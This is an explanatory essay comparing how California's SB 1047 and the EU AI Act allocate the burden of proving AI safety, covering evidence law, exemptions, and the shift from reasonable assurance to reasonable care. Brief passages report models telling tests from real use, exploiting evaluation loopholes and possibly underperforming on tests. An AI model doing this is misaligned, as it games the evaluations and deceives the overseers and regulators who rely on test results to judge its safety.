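# Burden of proof in AI legislation: California's SB 1047 and the EU AI Act's conformity assessment

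## What it means for a law to assign the burden of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to establish a disputed fact. Whoever carries it loses if the evidence falls short. The idea comes from the courtroom, but it also matters in safety regulation, where a legislature worried about a dangerous product must decide whether the maker has to show that it is safe or someone else has to show that it is unsafe. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this choice harder than usual because even the companies that build the most capable systems cannot always establish what those systems can do. California and the European Union (EU) both faced this choice. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The EU's AI Act entered into force the same year, and the EU amended it in July 2026.

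### Production, persuasion and presumption

Lawyers often use "burden of proof" for two separate duties, as Méndez points out in *Presumptions and Burden of Proof*, a 2003 comparison of California and federal evidence rules. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. A customer who sues over a broken contract but offers no evidence that a contract existed loses before the other side has to answer. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker. If a pedestrian sues a driver for carelessness and the jurors cannot make up their minds, the pedestrian loses. California's Evidence Code uses "burden of proof" only for the duty to persuade, a usage that Méndez thinks is likely to mislead practitioners.

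The standard of proof fixes how convincing the evidence must be. A court may acquit someone of assault because a reasonable doubt remains, while a civil court orders the same person to pay damages because the assault more likely than not took place. A high standard does not by itself mean that the accuser must bring the evidence. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) shows why. Suppose both parties know what is on an authentic videotape of an accident, and both expect the court to rule for the plaintiff if nobody plays it. If the defendant does not play the tape, the court can infer that it shows carelessness, whether the law requires 1 percent certainty or 99 percent.

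A rebuttable presumption is a fact the law takes as true until someone shows otherwise. In California, for example, a person who proves that she correctly addressed and mailed a letter need not also prove that it arrived. Presumptions vary in strength. According to Méndez, the presumption about letters ends as soon as the addressee offers some evidence that the letter didn't arrive, and the jury then weighs the evidence as usual. A stronger presumption applies when a driver breaks a speed limit and injures someone the limit exists to protect. The law presumes that the driver was careless, and the driver has to persuade the jury that speeding was reasonable in the circumstances. One clause in a statute can therefore change who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

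A duty such as "take reasonable care" sets out what a company must do, but not who must prove in court that the company did or did not do it. California has general rules for this. Under section 500 of the Evidence Code, printed in Justia's *CA Ev Code § 500* (2024), each party has the burden of proof on the facts essential to its own claim or defence. The normal civil standard is a preponderance of the evidence, which the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for federal juries, explains as "more probably true than not true". Section 521, printed in Justia's *CA Ev Code § 521* (2025), specifically puts the burden of proving carelessness on the party alleging it.

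A statute that only orders a company to take care therefore leaves the accuser to prove that the company was careless. Legislators who want a different result must write it into the statute. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), for example, a developer that kept notices of whistleblower rights posted in its workplaces, and gave equivalent notice to new and remote staff, would have been presumed to have met its duty to inform employees. The bill gave neither side a presumption on the far weightier duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe. It listed four considerations, such as the quality of the developer's safety plan, that were "relevant but not conclusive".

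### Five questions for reading a safety law

A law can assign a duty separately from the burden of proving compliance, so the wording of a duty is a poor guide to how demanding the law is. That also depends on who must produce evidence, about what, and when, as well as who judges the evidence and what happens if it is missing. These rules are nearly opposite in two familiar legal models, approval before sale, which the United States and many other countries use for new medicines, and the negligence suit, in which an injured person claims compensation.

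| Question | Approval before sale | Negligence suit after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Who must produce evidence? | The company that wants to sell | The injured person |
| About what? | That the product is safe and works for its stated use | That the company was careless and that this caused the injury |
| When? | Before release | After the injury |
| Who judges it? | A specialist agency | A judge or jury |
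| What happens if it is missing? | The company may not sell | The company pays nothing and may go on selling |

The last row matters most because it shapes what the parties do before anyone reaches a decision. In Hay and Spier's model, the party with the burden presents the evidence if it is favourable. The opponent presents nothing, whether or not the evidence is favourable, because presenting it would cost money without changing the outcome. A drug company runs clinical trials because it can't sell its drug without them. A company that faces only a possible negligence suit has other reasons to test, such as protecting its reputation and avoiding damages, but it can launch without a test result.

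The negligence model also assumes that an injured person can get the evidence. Courts have a procedure called discovery that lets one party demand documents and data from the other. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines how discovery works when the evidence is inside proprietary software. It describes how a claimant must know something about the system to justify a request for access, but the company need not grant access until the claimant has justified the request. The clearest figures come from criminal trials involving TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts declined to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings where a party contested access.

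A challenger may need luck to get access, as one of the exceptions shows. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey court granted access to TrueAllele's code after the defence pointed to a similar program, FST. An audit of FST's code had found an undocumented design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt. That audit was possible only because another court had already ordered FST's code disclosed. DNA software is simpler than a large language model, and a criminal defendant is in a different position from a person suing for damages, so the 21 refusals do not predict how AI negligence cases will go. Still, Cen and colleagues find similar difficulties in suits against AI companies. In the *New York Times* copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI, the newspaper said it had spent more than 150 hours gathering evidence on machines that OpenAI supplied for searching its training data. The results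 stored on one of the machines were then deleted, and each side blamed the other.

Even with full access, a claimant has to connect the company's conduct to the injury. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) attribute much of the difficulty of doing this to the technology, which is opaque, unpredictable and in some cases continues to learn after release. They propose easing the burden of proof on victims.

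### The case for a burden on developers

Most proposals to put the burden of proof on AI developers start from the fact that developers know more than regulators. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It argues that having developers identify adequate safety practices is more efficient because they have much better information and expertise than regulators. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds the same reasoning in several proposals and proves a theorem about which regulations can make shifting the burden to developers work. For some regulations, no mechanism achieves the intended result.

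When California courts consider departing from the usual allocation of the burden of proof, they look at four factors: what each party knows about the fact, who has access to the evidence, which result is better public policy if nobody proves the fact, and how probable the fact is. The California Supreme Court applied these factors in *Aydin Corp. v. First State Ins. Co.* (1998), which involved a manufacturer whose site in Palo Alto was contaminated with industrial chemicals. The manufacturer's insurance excluded pollution unless the discharge was "sudden and accidental", and the court had to decide who must prove that. The ordinary rule put the burden on the manufacturer, and the court, by four votes to three, saw no reason to change it. The manufacturer knew its own site better than a distant insurer did. Putting the burden on the insurer would also "reward ignorance", because a company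 that never looked for leaks would have had a better chance of being paid. A similar worry applies to an AI developer that could avoid liability by not testing for dangerous abilities.

Hay and Spier turn these considerations into arithmetic. To keep the cost of presenting evidence low, a court should give the burden to the plaintiff only if

*probability of carelessness × plaintiff's cost of showing it* is less than *probability of care × defendant's cost of showing it*.

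Suppose, with invented figures, that one developer in ten is careless, that proving carelessness costs a claimant $2 million, and that proving care costs a developer $100,000. The expected cost of proof is $200,000 if the claimant carries the burden and $90,000 if the developer does, so the developer should carry it. If better access to records cut the claimant's cost to $500,000, the expected cost with the burden on the claimant would fall to $50,000, and the claimant should carry it instead.

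When a company uses a system only in-house, a regulator may not know there is anything to ask about. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem much like the one claimants face in court. A regulator needs facts such as computing power and capabilities to establish that a law covers a developer, but often has no authority to demand those facts until it has established that the law applies.

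Another argument is that whoever creates a risk for others should answer for it. *Affirmative safety* (2024) borrows from nuclear safety and other high-risk fields, and proposes that developers show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws on international law, citing Judge Weeramantry's dissent when New Zealand tried to continue its case over nuclear tests at the International Court of Justice. Weeramantry reasoned that where damage may be irreversible, the burden should fall on the party causing the threat, since that party may hold most of the information about it. The paper applies this reasoning to AI developers, arguing that they "should fully understand the threat posed by their products" before selling them. This is an attractive standard, but the main objection to it starts from the doubt that developers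 currently understand their products that well.

### The case against

It is harder to prove that something is safe than that it is dangerous, because one good demonstration can prove a danger, while proving safety means ruling out every possible danger. Engineers of conventional machines try to do this by listing all the hazards before operation and dealing with each. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that this method fails for AI because developers discover new capabilities and risks only once they test a system in conditions like those of real use. The paper proposes that developers argue for narrower claims, for instance that a system is safe for a specified group of users, or no riskier than an existing one, which keeps the burden of proof on developers but changes what they must prove.

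Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests may miss a dangerous capability before release. They also report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. When a test is inconclusive, the burden of proof determines whether the model can be released. The test blocks release if the developer must prove that the model lacks the dangerous ability, but not if a regulator must prove that the model has it.

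Blocking a release also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's position an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. A demanding burden of proof can prevent or delay benefits in medicine, research and education, where people already use these systems.

A legal duty to supply proof is workable only if someone has settled what counts as proof and who will examine it. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering approval before release for the most advanced AI, but lists several steps governments should take before applying it. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, EU legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They explain that delays in setting technical standards and establishing national authorities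 had made compliance more burdensome than expected and threatened to raise costs significantly.

The two sides are partly arguing about different burdens. Developers have the test results, the training records and the staff who understand them. This is a strong reason to make them *produce* evidence, but a weaker reason to make them lose whenever doubt remains, because nobody knows the answers to some of the most important questions. Hay and Spier assume that both parties can reach evidence that settles the dispute, so their cost comparison helps little where no such evidence exists. The choice then depends on which mistake is worse, keeping a safe system off the market or letting a dangerous one onto it. That depends on how bad the harm could be, and SB 1047 and the AI Act address quite different harms.

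### The two laws

The California Legislature wrote SB 1047 to prevent critical harm, which meant mass casualties from, for example, biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, or similarly grave harms. The final version would have applied to developers of covered models, chiefly AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The state's Attorney General could have sued over violations. Earlier drafts offered a limited duty exemption for models that developers determined to be low-risk, and required reasonable assurance instead of the final text's reasonable care. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August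 2024 and the Senate on 29 August, but Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. California has since adopted a different statute, SB 53, under which large developers send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The EU AI Act covers many more systems than SB 1047 and mostly more ordinary harms. Apart from outright bans, its strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which are classified by their purpose or by their safety role in a regulated product, such as a medical device. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the requirements. In most cases the provider carries out this assessment itself. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Digital Omnibus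 postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the timetable that its research service updated in October 2026, the Act should be fully effective on 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, the burden of proof on providers of high-risk systems does not yet apply.

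## Exemptions for AI that its developer shows to be low-risk

SB 1047 selects AI for strict rules mainly by the number of computing operations used to train a model, while the AI Act mainly uses a system's purpose. Both criteria are rough and inevitably cover some AI that poses little risk. Legislators in California and the EU therefore considered exempting a developer from most duties if it could show that its own model or system was safe.

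### The positive safety determination

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), on 7 February 2024. The introduced version required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was the ability to enable critical harm in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model. The developer also had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later changes to the model, such as extra training or access to new tools.

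A developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so the bill allowed it to compare the planned model with another one. The developer could make a positive safety determination if the new model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks (standard tests of ability) than a model that already had such a determination. The comparison could also be with a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer then had to send a certificate explaining its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would have created. The Division did not have to approve the certificate.

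A developer that could not make a positive safety determination before training could still train the model unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It first had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and write a safety and security protocol. After training, it had to test the model, and it could make the determination then if the results were good enough. Otherwise, it needed reasonable safeguards before release and had to certify its compliance every year.

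An unreasonable determination gave the developer no protection. The February text treated a determination as unreasonable if it was wrong because the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a body such as the US AI Safety Institute, had identified it by the time of release. The bill did not specify who would have to prove in court whether a determination was reasonable. The Attorney General could have argued that the developer had to prove a reasonable determination as a defence, and the developer could have replied that the state had to prove the absence of a reasonable one.

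### A new name and a new standard

By the 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the positive safety determination had become the "limited duty exemption". Developers no longer had to decide before training whether a model qualified, because the text now said "may" rather than "shall". The comparison with a safe model became stricter, because the new model could not have greater general capability, whatever its benchmark scores. Under a clause added in March, a developer that claimed the exemption wrongly but in good faith counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties.

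The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature printed on 5 June changed the standard to require a developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to one. Under the bill's definition, this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". It also added the $100 million threshold for covered models.

After that last change, the exemption still depended on "all benchmarks relevant under" the definition of a covered model, but the definition no longer mentioned benchmarks. Developers would have had to guess which tests counted until the Frontier Model Division issued guidance, which was not due until July 2026.

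### Could a developer have met the test?

Opponents attacked the determination from the start. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published the week Wiener introduced the bill, the AI policy writer Dean Ball described the determination as the precautionary principle applied before training. To show how hard it would be to exclude misuse, Ball posed as the IT director of a wastewater plant and asked GPT-4, in broken English, for an email telling all employees to reset their passwords. GPT-4 wrote the email, which a hacker could have used for phishing. Whether such an email leads to disaster depends on the plant's security, which an AI developer cannot inspect.

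This example probably falls outside the bill, because a hacker can get a phishing email without a covered model. Ball's stronger argument is that developers can predict a model's benchmark scores reasonably well before training, but not every specific capability, since some emerge unexpectedly. The comparison with an existing model used general scores to rule out specific dangers, which they probably cannot do reliably.

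In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), posted on the blog *Marginal Revolution* in April, Ball wrote that the bill made developers "guarantee" that their models had no hazardous capability. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had needed to guarantee that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. No version of the bill required a guarantee, and his comparison leaves out the bill's focus on catastrophes that a covered model would make significantly easier to cause.

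In April, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) also argued that developers would have to certify their determinations under penalty of perjury when the certainty required was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". Ball believed that a developer who was simply wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. That overstates the risk, since perjury in California generally requires knowingly making a false statement. However, the state's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as if the speaker knew it was false. A cautious developer would have certified its test results and reasoning without claiming outright that the model was harmless.

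CalChamber's best-known objection was that a developer had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until it had made the determination, which CalChamber called a "perpetual catch-22". Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, similarly objected in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that companies would have to certify safety before they had begun testing. The Senate Judiciary Committee had already answered this objection in an April 2024 analysis that shares the bill's title. The bill only required a developer to determine, before training, *whether* it could make the determination. The committee expected that most developers would be unable to, and pointed out that they could still train their models with safeguards in place.

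Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made much the same reply to Ball in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, treating the determination as an optional exemption. His *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* described the normal course as securing the model during training and demonstrating its safety afterwards. Ball responded in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that developers without a determination faced many requirements, several of them likely to be time-consuming. Both were right, since developers did not need the exemption to train a model, but complying with the bill without it would have been expensive.

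Mowshowitz also worried that the exemption was too easy to get. A developer could deliberately weaken a model's benchmark scores, for example by leaving out relevant training data. A newer and more dangerous model could also score lower than an older one simply because only the older one had been trained to do well on the tests. A model might recognise a test and underperform. Each exempt model could also become the point of comparison for the next, so one mistaken exemption would cast doubt on every exemption that relied on it.

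### Why the Assembly committee removed it

The exemption was removed in June 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing it in an analysis of the bill for a hearing on 18 June, two months before the better-known August amendments. The committee found it confusing that developers were to assess a model before it existed, and quoted CalChamber's catch-22 argument to explain why. CalChamber had changed its wording to refer to "reasonable assurance", but the argument was the same one that the Senate committee had answered in April. It was weaker by June because the bill no longer required developers to consider the exemption.

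The committee also reasoned that SB 1047 assumed models above a certain computing threshold to be inherently risky, so it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset of these models". This is a better reason, but it fits badly with the rest of the analysis, where the committee accepted that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless", and that testing them rigorously might make no sense once much larger models existed. Its solution was to let the Frontier Model Division change the threshold by regulation from 2027. A developer with good evidence that its own model was low-risk would therefore have had to wait for the state to reclassify a whole group of models.

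Suppose a developer plans to spend $150 million on computing power to train a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, and expects the model to be weaker than existing safe models.

| Text | What the developer must show | What its model's weakness excuses it from |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | The model will score below a safe model on all relevant benchmarks | Most duties, including the safety protocol, tests after training, safeguards before release and annual certificates |
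| 16 April | The same, and that the model has no greater general capability than the safe one | The same duties |
| 5 June | The same comparison, now under the "reasonable assurance" standard | The same duties |
| Committee's text, 18 June | Its safety protocol gives reasonable assurance that the model will not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Nothing |

Under the first three texts, the developer would have had to compare its model with one that had an exemption of its own, or that was outside the bill's scope and clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. Years on sale without incident would not have been enough to qualify a rival's model. The 5 June text allowed a penalty for a false claim of up to 10 percent of the computing cost for a first violation, or $15 million here, and up to 30 percent, or $45 million, for a later one. A developer spending $90 million would not have had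 to prove anything, because its model would no longer have been covered.

Under the committee's text, the same developer would have had to write the protocol, be able to shut the model down, assess it before release and certify its own compliance each year. From 2028 the developer would also have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. Evidence that the model was weak would have justified fewer safeguards, but it would not have ended these duties.

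Some supporters of the bill regretted the removal and argued that it raised the cost of compliance without improving safety. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, written about the 5 June text, had said that the exemption did an excellent job of keeping the rules away from harmless models. The supporters' argument is convincing for models that really are weak. The removal could have improved safety only where a developer wrongly believed that its model was harmless, because without the exemption that developer would have had to plan tests and safeguards. How often developers would make this mistake depends on how well they can predict capabilities, which Ball and the bill's supporters disagreed about.

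### The EU's exemption for sensitive uses

The AI Act contains an exemption much like the one California dropped. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, scoring creditworthiness and marking exams, and systems intended for these uses are normally high-risk. Article 6(3) makes an exception for a system that does not pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

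- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a draft.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. An example is a tool that checks whether a teacher's marks depart from the teacher's usual pattern.
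- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by translating documents.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, finances or reliability. Software could therefore qualify for the exemption if it removes duplicate job applications, but not if it scores the applicants.

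The provider makes this judgement itself and does not need anyone's approval. Article 6(4) requires it to document its assessment before it puts the system on the market and to give the document to national authorities on request. Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think the provider is wrong must evaluate the system. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. The provider faces a fine if it does not comply, or if it misclassified the system to get around the rules. The provider thus carries a burden of production, while the authority has to find doubtful cases and challenge them.

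The original Act required providers to register exempted systems in an EU database, with the condition they relied on and a short summary of their reasons, because authorities cannot challenge a classification they don't know about. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting this duty, which would have left only the provider's own document. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in a joint opinion in January 2026, warning that the deletion would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption when they should not. The Digital Omnibus, as adopted in July, kept the duty in a simplified form.

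The Omnibus also gave providers more influence over the classification of AI in regulated products, where a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component. Under its preamble, a system has a safety function if its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems meant only for convenience, user assistance or better performance have no safety function. Because the provider's purpose is part of the definition, the provider does not have to show that an otherwise high-risk system is harmless.

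### The presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act puts a heavier burden on developers of the largest general-purpose models, which SB 1047 also targeted. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These rules have applied since August 2025.

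The provider can rebut the presumption. Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it must reject them, and the model remains subject to the extra duties.

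The $150 million model would be well above this threshold. Its developer could argue, much as under SB 1047's exemption, that the model is weaker than the best ones available. This argument would be relevant because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But the developer would have to convince the Commission, whereas California's exemption would have taken effect on the developer's own certificate. If the evidence were inconclusive, the Commission would reject the argument. By contrast, a provider relying on Article 6(3) can sell its system as low-risk unless an authority finds that it is not.

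## SB 1047's change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care

After the exemption was removed in June 2024, every developer of a covered model had the same general duty, and the dispute turned to how demanding that duty should be. The June text required a safety and security protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August, Senator Wiener changed this standard to "reasonable care" throughout the bill. The change shifted the test from how well the evidence supported a conclusion about safety to how the developer behaved.

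### The two duties compared

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), describes the duties in the bill's June text. That text defined reasonable assurance only as something less than certainty. The final text, which the California Legislature passed, left reasonable care undefined because negligence law already gives the phrase a meaning.

| Subject | June text | Final text |
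|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Following it gives reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Following it satisfies the duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model |
| Tests | The protocol names tests and results that would give reasonable assurance that the risk is not unreasonable | The protocol names a testing procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate whether the risk is unreasonable |
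| Safeguards | The developer implements reasonable safeguards before release | The developer takes reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards before release |
| Ban on release | Applies if there is an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm | Applies if there is an unreasonable risk that the model "will cause or materially enable" one |
| Outside audit | From 2028, no release without an accredited auditor's certificate | From 2026, a yearly audit, but no certificate needed for release |

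The testing requirements changed the most. The June version of the bill required developers to write down, before training, which test results would be good enough. The final version required only a careful testing procedure, without requiring developers to define a passing result.

The amended bill kept a narrower ban on release in section 22603(c), which did not mention care. A developer could in principle have tested as thoroughly as any competitor and still have broken the law, because the ban depended on whether the model posed an "unreasonable risk" rather than on the developer's effort. However, the bill never defined that term, so a court might have asked much the same questions as in a negligence case.

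For reasonable care, section 22606(b) listed four considerations:

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
- the quality and rigour of the developer's work to investigate, document, evaluate and manage the risks

A similar list in the June text was only meant to inform model jury instructions, which the state's Judicial Council could have declined to adopt. The August amendments made the considerations part of the law, but only as "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer with the best protocol in the industry could still have lost in court. The comparison with competitors could also have helped a careless developer if the whole industry was careless, although a court could have rejected that excuse.

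### What the developer had to produce

Before training a covered model, the developer had to write its protocol, publish a copy and send that copy to the Attorney General. It could black out trade secrets, confidential information and details that would endanger public safety, but the Attorney General could demand the full version. The developer also had to record its pre-release tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep those records for as long as the model was available plus five years.

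An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from January 2026. The Government Operations Agency would have taken over the main tasks of the abandoned Frontier Model Division. It would have had until January 2027 to issue binding rules for these audits, so the first auditors might have had to work without them. Those auditors would have had to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care before any court had applied the phrase to a frontier model. A critical audit would not have stopped a release, but the developer would have had to publish the report with redactions.

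The last document was a statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The officer had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent them, and how the officer had verified compliance. The developer had up to 30 days after first releasing the model to submit the statement, and no official had to approve the model or read about it before the public could use it.

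These duties placed a burden of production on developers from the start of training, before any lawsuit. They would also have spared the Attorney General much of the difficulty private claimants face in getting evidence, because the state could have obtained the protocol and the audit report on request. The signed statement might have been especially useful in court because it recorded the company's own doubts about its safeguards. Company lawyers would probably have worded it very cautiously for the same reason.

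### What the Attorney General would have had to prove

The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care did not shift the burden of persuasion. The final text did not assign that burden, so California's ordinary rule would have applied, and the Attorney General would have had to prove that the developer had more likely than not failed to take reasonable care. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the June enforcement provisions also relied on lawsuits by the Attorney General and did not require developers to disprove the claims.

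The amendment changed what the state had to prove. Suppose a developer runs the same biological weapons tests as its competitors, and the results neither show that the model would help a novice nor rule it out. Under the June text, the Attorney General could have argued that inconclusive results cannot give reasonable assurance. The state would have carried the burden of proof, but it could have used the uncertainty as evidence. Under the final text, the same results would have been much weaker evidence. The state would have had to show that a reasonable developer would have tested further, added safeguards or delayed the release, and the competitors' similar tests would have helped the defence.

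The amendment therefore reduced the legal risk that uncertainty posed for developers without changing the burden of persuasion. It is hard to say by how much, because no court interpreted either version. A judge might have read "reasonable assurance" leniently, or might have found that releasing a model whose dangers nobody had ruled out was itself an unreasonable risk.

### Penalties and injunctions

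To win a civil penalty from a developer under the final text, the Attorney General would have had to prove that a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. None of these had to amount to a critical harm. A developer whose poor security let thieves copy its model might have faced a penalty even if nobody misused the copy.

The maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. The developer of a model trained with $200 million of computing power would have faced up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, punitive damages and legal costs.

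A developer that never wrote a protocol, but harmed and endangered nobody, would have paid no civil penalty, though the state could still have asked for an injunction, a court order to comply. The June version of the bill had restricted drastic remedies such as a full shutdown to cases of harm or imminent risk, but had not restricted fines in this way. Calvin writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that an injunction under California law requires a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury. He describes this bar as "high but reachable when truly necessary", and missing paperwork alone might not have met it.

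The final text of SB 1047 allowed injunctions for any violation and penalties for harms short of critical harm, so the state could act before a disaster. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) incorrectly reported that the Attorney General could now sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already happened. The AI company Anthropic, which had lobbied for narrower enforcement, more accurately complained that injunctions before any harm were still possible.

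The August amendments also removed the penalty of perjury. A dishonest statement of compliance would instead have fallen under existing California law on false documents submitted to public agencies. Brookings doubted that the change made much difference, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely.

### Can a developer prove that a model is safe?

Caltech researchers who opposed the bill said it was "virtually impossible" to show that every possible use of a model was safe. Brookings agreed, since developers cannot fully elicit a large model's capabilities and the methods for doing so are still immature, but replied that the bill had never required such proof. When the researchers published their letter, the standard was reasonable assurance, which the bill expressly distinguished from practical certainty.

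The reply refutes the objection as the researchers worded it, but not a narrower version of it. The definition did not require developers to be nearly certain, but it also did not specify how sure they had to be, so a company with inconclusive tests could not have known whether it had complied. Brookings thought the change to reasonable care probably meant less rigour in safety but more legal certainty, because courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years. The gain in certainty was probably modest, though, since a court cannot work out from past cases about careless drivers and doctors how many biological weapons tests a careful AI developer runs.

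Anthropic's objection was about who should decide what counts as good evidence. In a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill unless legislators amended it. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to enforce standards before any harm occurred, and that an agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily choose the wrong ones. As evidence, it cited its own safety policy, which senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting. The first product launch under the policy still "uncovered many ambiguities".

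Anthropic wanted developers to write and publish their own protocols. Before a catastrophe, the state would step in only if a company failed to write, publish or implement its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its protocol fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the harm. The letter also argued that developers, unlike laptop makers, should answer for other people's misuse because they can train a model to refuse, while a laptop maker cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using its product.

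Anthropic's experience is good evidence that detailed rules would have aged quickly. It is weaker evidence for waiting until after a catastrophe, because liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and a mass-casualty attack could cost far more. Anthropic was also one of the few companies the bill would have regulated, and it already had the kind of protocol that its own proposal required.

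Legislators accepted much of Anthropic's proposal. They dropped the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, limited the penalties and made the quality of a developer's safety protocol relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. They kept the power to seek injunctions before harm occurred and the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. On 21 August, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. It still worried that poorly run audits could bring back the enforcement it had opposed.

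Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's co-sponsors, argued for the new standard in his overview of the amendments. He wrote that the law should concentrate on testing and reducing risk because models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm. He also explained that developers no longer had to specify their tests before training because one test's result often determines what to try next. These are sound reasons to judge a developer's conduct instead of the outcome, but they do not explain why a developer that skipped its tests should escape a fine until someone was in danger. Calvin attributed that change to stakeholders' concerns about premature enforcement.

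Some supporters thought the compromise gave up too much. Brookings believed the limits on enforcement, which it exaggerated, had made the bill much less protective. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, thought the concessions weakened the protections "somewhat" but still called the bill the best light-touch one anyone was going to get.

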